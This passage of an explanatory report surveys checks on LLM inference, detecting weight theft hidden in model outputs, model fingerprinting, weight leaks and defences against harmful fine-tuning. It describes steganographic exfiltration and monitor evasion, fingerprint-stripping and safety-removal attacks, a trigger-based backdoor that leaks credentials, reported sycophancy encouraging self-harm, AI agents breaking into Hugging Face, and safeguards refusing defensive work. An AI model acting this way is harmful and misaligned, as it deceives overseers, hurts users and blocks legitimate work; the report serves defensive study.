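Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, closes that gap by checking each token choice. It measures how far the client's token was from being selected under the agreed model and seed. The client only has to record the text, the settings and the seed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They ran nine set-ups per model, each with 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16, a wrong seed or slightly more randomness.

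With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means every faulty batch looks worse than every honest one. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, honest runs on two kinds of chip varied so much that the method could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness. It could detect the increase when the auditor used the same chips and software as the client.

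A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values. It detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it does not check where the words came from. These tests did not include fine-tuning among their deliberate faults either, so the results don't show how well the methods would enforce a ban on it.

A client that breaks the rules only occasionally is harder to catch. If the bank uses 4-bit weights for 1 per cent of its answers, a random sample of 299 answers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, it would also flag about three honest answers in that sample, so one flagged answer would not be enough to accuse the bank.

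Even a clear failure on a rerun may be an accident. Karvonen and colleagues mention that some companies running Kimi K2 matched a reference version's use of software tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. They also describe a bug in Anthropic's own service that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found it. A rerun shows that something differs from the agreed set-up, but the auditor has to investigate why.

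### Catching weights hidden in answers

Rerunning a model's answers can also help detect theft of its weights. Someone who controls the model's server but cannot send the weights file out directly could hide pieces of it in the model's choice of words. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and reassemble the file.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging every request, answer and seed, and rerunning a random sample on a separate server. The prompt and seed determine almost every word, which leaves little room for a hidden message. The researchers tested the method on four models with 500 real chat prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens.

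In calculations for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the text's capacity for stolen data. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights through roughly a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

It is unclear how many false alarms this would produce, because the paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1 per cent) and its list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² per cent (0.01 per cent). If these are rates per token, a 500-token answer would contain up to five false flags at the first rate. At the second, about one such answer in 20 would contain any.

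Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found a worse problem when they applied Rinberg and colleagues' earlier rule to long series of answers. They raised an alarm as soon as one token fell into the rule's most suspicious category, and nearly every honest series of 250 answers set it off. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this result partly reflects the later researchers' decision to raise an alarm on a single token.

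Their own method adds up evidence across answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, as long as prompts and equipment stay similar to those used for calibration. It caught every simulated thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It missed some slower leaks by thieves who knew the seed, including every such leak tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At the leak rates it missed, stealing a terabyte of weights would take hundreds of trillions of tokens or more, but a short secret such as a password could still leak.

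Both methods depend on the thief being unable to alter the logs, predict which answers the auditor will rerun, or take the weights out another way. They therefore suit servers run by the developer or a trusted cloud company. They also suit sealed weights on a client's premises if someone other than the client controls the logs. They don't help if the client can read the weights, because the client can then copy the file.

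### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof could let someone check that an answer came from a particular model without rerunning the model or seeing its weights. The company running the model first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof that the committed model generated each answer. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing, and the checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

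Until recently, cryptographically proving which model produced an output was practical only for small models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved one inference by GPT-2, a model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. In tests for *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large took 526 seconds on an ordinary processor, with an input of only 16 tokens.

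*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes two much faster systems, Solberg's own Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve. The tests in the table used different hardware and inputs, so the times give only a rough idea of progress.

| Test | Model | Length | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | One inference | Under 25 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
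| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A bank with a million such requests a day would pay $64,000 to prove them all, or $640 to prove a random 1 per cent. According to Song, generating a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same input with ordinary software. Song and Solberg each built a competing system, so independent measurements of FlashProve would be useful.

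Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

Both systems' proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. The bank would have to serve this version to its users, because the proof does not cover the original. The developer might have to repeat its safety tests on the new version.

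Researchers have also proposed methods that need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that takes only milliseconds but relies on an assumption about how far different models' internal values differ. Song checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation. With the default settings, an answer can pass even if just under half of the computation is wrong.

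A developer that already holds the weights can rerun a request for about 2 per cent of the cost of a Sable proof. Proofs make more sense when the person checking, such as a regulator or one of the bank's customers, isn't allowed to have the weights. Like a rerun, a proof covers only the answers someone asks about.

### Recognising a model in a stranger's product

A developer investigating a stranger's product has no access to its logs, seeds or internal values. To prepare for this, the developer can plant fingerprints before releasing a model by fine-tuning it to give particular odd answers to secret, odd prompts. An unrelated model would almost never give those answers.

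*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery et al., 2025) reports planting 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B without making it noticeably less capable. A large supply is useful because the developer can't reuse a fingerprint's secret prompt after revealing it in a public dispute. The developer can also plant different fingerprints in each client's copy, so that if a copy leaks, its answers can identify the client that received it.

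Natural fingerprints require no advance preparation, because every model picks up peculiarities in training. *LLMmap* (2024) identifies which of 42 language model versions is running, with over 95 per cent accuracy, from the answers to about eight questions. If the suspected model's weights are public, a developer can compare them directly with its own model's weights, which usually gives much stronger evidence than comparing answers.

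A developer can also compare large samples of answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this method in *Model Equality Testing* to check 31 commercial services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of them did not match what Meta's published weights produce. The test is sensitive to changes, so a fine-tuned version of Llama would also fail it.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) identifies derived models by testing whether a suspect model agrees with the original more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 per cent of the models the test identified as derived were derived, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the derived models. A developer would need stronger evidence than that before accusing a company of theft.

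### How many matches are enough?

Suppose a developer has ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model gives the expected answer to each with a probability of 1 per cent. If the prompts are independent, the probability of *k* matches is:

C(10, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of ten. The probabilities for three to ten matches add up to about 0.000114, so three or more matches would occur by chance about once in 8,800 tests.

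That is strong evidence if the developer already suspected one particular product. If it tests 1,000 unrelated products, it has about an 11 per cent chance of falsely accusing at least one. Requiring four matches reduces this chance to about 0.2 per cent.

The prompts may not be independent. If the expected answers to all ten share an unusual style, a model that writes that way could match most of them. In the extreme case, where a model matches either all ten or none, three or more matches would occur once in 100 tests. The developer should use prompts that have little in common and, before testing the suspect model, measure how often many unrelated models match them.

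Fine-tuning can also erase some fingerprints. If each of the ten has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, the developer has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least three matches. If the survival rate is 20 per cent, that chance falls to about 32 per cent.

### How well fingerprints survive

Nasery and colleagues found that their planted fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) found that planted fingerprints can also survive merging (combining the weights of several models), but that watermarks (statistical patterns in a model's text) did not.

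Fingerprints in the weights seem to be more durable. *AWM* (2025) compares two models' weight files after correcting for rearrangements that leave a model's behaviour unchanged. The method correctly classified all 60 pairs of related models and all 90 pairs of unrelated ones in its test. The changes between related models included fine-tuning, long periods of further training, and pruning, which compresses a model by removing part of it. With only 90 unrelated pairs, though, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

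A fingerprint that survives ordinary changes may still fail against someone who wants to remove it. Nasery and colleagues defeated all ten of the fingerprinting methods they attacked in a later paper, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), while keeping the models useful. A developer that finds no match therefore can't conclude that the product is unrelated to its model.

### Cursor and Kimi

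When Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, the announcement did not name the model it was built on. Within about a day, a developer examining Cursor's network traffic found a model name beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl", which suggested that Composer 2 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with further training by reinforcement learning.

The name was a good clue, but an internal label can be out of date or wrong. A Moonshot employee then said that Composer 2's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's, and asked why Cursor had not respected the licence. An identical tokenizer does not prove that Cursor used Kimi's weights, because a company can copy a tokenizer without using the weights. Cursor soon confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

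Moonshot then said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. From the outside, this had looked like a breach because Cursor's reported revenue of more than $2 billion a year was far above the level at which Moonshot's public licence requires a product to display the Kimi name. The employee deleted the earlier post, and a Cursor co-founder said that not mentioning Kimi from the start was "a miss".

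Outsiders had therefore identified the model correctly, but they were apparently wrong about the breach. They could read the public licence but not the commercial agreement, whose terms remain private. Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the original model. If so, Cursor did most of the work on Composer 2, though it was still derived from Kimi.

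### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model was harder to settle. Huawei published the model's weights at the end of June 2025. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Reuters could not establish who was behind the group.

HonestAGI measured the spread of the values in each layer's attention weights and compared how that spread changed across layers in the two models. The patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

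Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying that it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not built it by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Parts of the published code carried an Alibaba copyright notice, but reusing code doesn't show that Huawei reused the weights.

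A correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing the correlation between unrelated models. A GitHub user, reportedly a Pangu developer, applied the same method to models from Baichuan and Alibaba and got 0.87. Models with similar designs may change in similar ways from layer to layer, so they could correlate highly even if they were trained independently. HonestAGI's result justified further investigation but did not prove that Huawei had copied Qwen. Training records or a better-tested comparison of the weights would be more convincing.

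Proof of copying would have shown that Huawei's claim to have trained its model independently was false, but its use of Qwen could still have been legal. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result if they keep certain notices.

### From a match to a breach

Strong matches on several independent fingerprints can show that a product uses the developer's model or one derived from it. To show a breach, the developer also has to find out how the company behind the product got the model and which terms applied. A fingerprint unique to one client's copy helps trace a leak to that copy, but the client may have been a victim of theft.

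If the only evidence is the product's answers, the company may not hold the weights. Its product could pass questions to the developer's hosted service, or to a cloud company that is allowed to sell the model. A developer that can read its own traffic can test for the first case by sending the product a secret prompt and checking whether the same text reaches its servers moments later. The company might also have distilled the developer's model. Distillation can pass on some natural fingerprints, and it may break different terms than copying the weights would.

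The developer should also be able to show that it chose the test fairly. Before contacting the product, it can give an independent expert a hash of its secret prompts and expected answers, along with the number of matches it will require. The expert can then run the test and confirm that the developer did not pick the prompts after seeing which ones matched.

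## What can still be enforced once a client has readable weights?

A developer that can prove a breach still has to make the client stop. If the developer hosts the model, it can close the client's account. But a client with readable weights can copy them, disconnect the machine from the internet and keep running the model after the licence ends.

A client can leave the filters that a developer supplies with the weights switched off, because they are separate programs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the loss of control with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading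 more than 3 million times a month.

A developer that gives readable weights to one client under a signed contract is in a better position than one that publishes them, because it knows who has the file and whom to sue. But it can lose that advantage if a single person leaks the file, as happened to Meta and Mistral.

### LLaMA and Miqu

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

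Meta did not deny the leak. It defended sharing models with researchers and said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta asked GitHub to remove one user's copy, describing it as unauthorised distribution and copyright infringement. That copy went offline, but the torrent stayed up.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a personal identifier that Meta had added to trace leaks. Meta did not mention an identifier in its statement to Vice.

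In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had vetted researchers and whether it had sent takedown notices or legal threats (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. Six weeks later, Meta released its next model, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

The second leak came from a business customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Its prompt format matched Mistral's, and people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory.

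Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was his company's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the leaked copy was watermarked, but did not say that the watermark had identified the customer. Mistral might have identified the customer from a short list of those with that version.

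Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the files. In the discussion below it, an anonymous user claimed that people had already converted the model back to a 16-bit format several times. Conversion makes the model easier to fine-tune, though it does not restore the lost precision.

Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and the company had better ones. It presumably also had a contract under which it could hold the customer responsible. But neither Meta nor Mistral appears to have sued anyone, so the leaks are weak evidence of what a court could achieve.

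### What can still put pressure on a client

The developer can withhold updates and support. This matters most to a client whose customers expect the newest model, such as a company selling a coding tool. It matters much less to an insurer that uses the model to sort documents and has already tested it on hundreds of cases. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* describes having a version that never changes as an advantage for such businesses.

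Takedown requests go to hosting sites. In the United States, a site that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice is generally protected from damages. If the uploader objects, the site normally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, but a site may remove them anyway to avoid trouble. Removal can stop casual users and companies that download only from reputable sites, but it has no effect on a client that already has the file.

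A developer can also ask a cloud company to stop serving the model. This can work against a client that rents its chips, as many do for the largest models, but not against one with its own servers. The cloud company must know which model its customer is running, and it may not want to lose the business. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that Microsoft benefits from having more models on its cloud service. A cloud company is more likely to agree if the developer has a legal claim, or if the cloud company also wants to sell the developer's other models.

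Lawsuits work best against an established company with assets, a reputation and a public product. A court can order the company to stop using the model (an injunction) and punish it if it disobeys. The developer can partly check compliance from outside by looking for the model's fingerprints in the product. An injunction does little against an anonymous uploader or a company in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

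US trade-secret law offers further remedies for weights that the developer has kept confidential. A court can award damages for the developer's losses and the client's unjust gains, plus up to twice that amount if the client acted wilfully and maliciously. In extraordinary circumstances, it can order officials to seize property before the client knows about the case. Seizure could help if the only unauthorized copy is on one known server, but not once thousands of people have downloaded the file.

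Regulators have the most influence over companies that need their approval or do business openly in their country. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company it had accused of deceiving users, to delete models developed with those users' photos. Like an auditor, a regulator can't prove that every copy is gone, but a company that lies to a regulator risks much more than a contract dispute.

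Governments can also restrict a whole class of models. The Decoder mentions July 2026 reports that the Trump administration planned to act against Chinese open-weight models. A ban could make US companies stop hosting or using them, although copies on private machines would keep working.

### Models that resist harmful fine-tuning

None of these remedies reaches every copy, so some researchers try to build limits into the weights themselves. Most of this work aims to keep a model safe even if someone fine-tunes it to help with crimes or weapons.

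Ordinary safety training does not achieve this. It teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a little further training can remove the refusals. Researchers measure this further training in steps, each one an update to the weights from a small batch of examples. Developers of new defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

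*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these re-tests. It tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of attack, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack, as a determined attacker would. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly they complied. Attacks counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general ability.

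Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. A defence called TAR lowered the worst-attack score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable in smaller trials.

Some defences did better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and to data that was only 2 per cent harmful. One defence, Booster, reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. It made almost no difference against the full attack. Booster might therefore protect against a client that fine-tunes carelessly, which is useful because Hossain and colleagues found that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

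The most resistant models never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed about 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models showed no loss in unrelated abilities and substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences withstood.

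Even so, an attack of that size is cheap. By the training formula used earlier, it takes:

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A single chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would finish in about 8.6 hours, which costs about $26 at $3 an hour. Finding suitable training data may be harder than paying for the chip, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle finding the data is.

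An easier way round the filter is to put dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a scientific paper found by a search tool, because the filtered models could still use it. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with another defence that helped against this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. The effectiveness of filtering also seems to depend on how developers do it, since it was ineffective in a separate test on gpt-oss. Hossain and colleagues did not focus on filtered models, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues.

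Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trained eight models to behave normally until someone edited the weights to remove their refusals, and then to give convincing but wrong answers to dangerous questions. An attacker can sometimes recover the correct answer by asking the same question repeatedly and looking for what the responses have in common. With 64 responses per question, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of the test questions on one model, and for considerably more on some others. Russinovich assumed that the attacker had no independent way to check the answers, and he describes the defence as "not a universal barrier".

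These defences cover only a small part of what a contract might limit. A client could still copy or resell a model that perfectly resisted harmful fine-tuning, let too many people use it, or fine-tune it for a harmless purpose that the contract forbids. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) is closer to what such a contract would need, because it examines whether a developer can prevent a released model from learning one chosen skill while leaving it useful for everything else.

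### Secret keys and withheld parts

Another idea is to make a model work properly only with a secret key. The key might be a password in the prompt, or a set of numbers that the software needs to unscramble the weights. This can keep someone who steals the file without the key from using the model properly. But a paying client needs the key to use the model, and can copy both. To prevent that, the developer has to keep the key inside protected hardware, which amounts to sealing the weights.

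A password in the prompt is weaker still, because the ability it hides remains in the weights. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the ability without the password.

The developer can instead keep part of the model on its own server. The client's machine does most of the calculation, sends the intermediate result to the developer, and gets back what it needs to continue. The developer can then count tokens and cut the client off, much as it can with an API.

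This slows the model down, because it has to repeat the exchange for every token. If each exchange adds 40 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds longer. The client also can't run the model offline. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model, and that nobody yet knows how much of a large one a developer would have to withhold.

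*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a compromise in which clients can fine-tune most of the weights, but the developer freezes, encrypts or withholds a small part that is important for safety. The researchers tested it only against low-budget fine-tuning of the open part. They excluded attacks that delete, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that these cost much more. A client determined to break the limit would probably try such attacks, so the results are little help in judging whether the method would stop that client.

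A developer could also release a model that works only on encrypted inputs and keep for itself the ability to encrypt them. However, Casper and colleagues note that existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. They suggest that developers could use partial releases to see how people use a model before deciding whether to publish all of it.

### What Microsoft and NVIDIA advise

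In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on the risks of open-weight models, mainly for the businesses that run them. As Help Net Security reports, the companies acknowledge that a developer's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. Clients therefore have to provide many of the protections that come with a hosted service, such as filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight.

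The paper sorts the risks into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. Its most specific advice is to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. The developer signs the original file cryptographically, and the client checks the signature to make sure nobody has altered its copy. If the file is unsigned, the client should record this as an unresolved risk.

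Behavioural tests can easily miss a deliberate change. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the model ran in a coding tool and a particular trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. A signature check would show that such a file was not the original, but not whether the original was safe.

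This advice helps only a client that wants to be protected, because one that means to break its contract can ignore the signature and leave out the filters. A developer could make the paper's recommendations compulsory by contract and have an auditor check that the client follows them, but the audit would cover only the copies that the client declared.

In December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that Microsoft and other companies helped develop. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the tools include tests for finding a model's weaknesses and further training to reduce them. A client could use the tests to check whether its fine-tuning had damaged a model's safeguards.

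### The case for releasing weights anyway

Many companies think open weights are worth the loss of control. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues against prohibiting them.

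One of the main arguments for giving clients readable weights is that a business running its own copy can keep using it if the developer raises prices, changes the terms or withdraws the model. The sudden shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June would not have stopped a downloaded model from working. The client can also move the same model between cloud companies, which gives it more bargaining power over price.

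Running a model locally can also protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers does not have to trust a developer's promise to delete its prompts or rely on a monitor that someone else operates. Entrepreneur adds that European companies that do the same can reduce their exposure to US legal requests, which can reach data that American providers store in Europe.

Supporters also argue that making weights available lets more people find and fix a model's faults. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed ones had misclassified its work as an attack, according to CBS News'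 *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

The signatories also have commercial interests, since chip makers and cloud companies earn money when clients run models themselves. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, and Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* reports that the company disputes the claim that openness inherently favours defenders.

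Much of the disagreement is about how much danger one more release adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a model with what people can already get. If similar abilities are cheap and easy to find elsewhere, releasing the model adds little risk. The framework reserves the strictest testing and outside audits for models that would exceed the best closed ones. It also warns that a comparison on release day is not enough, because later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous than it was when the developer tested it.

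A developer can apply the same comparison to a single client. If the client could download an equally good model from someone else, strict controls on the developer's weights may protect the developer's revenue but will do little to prevent misuse.
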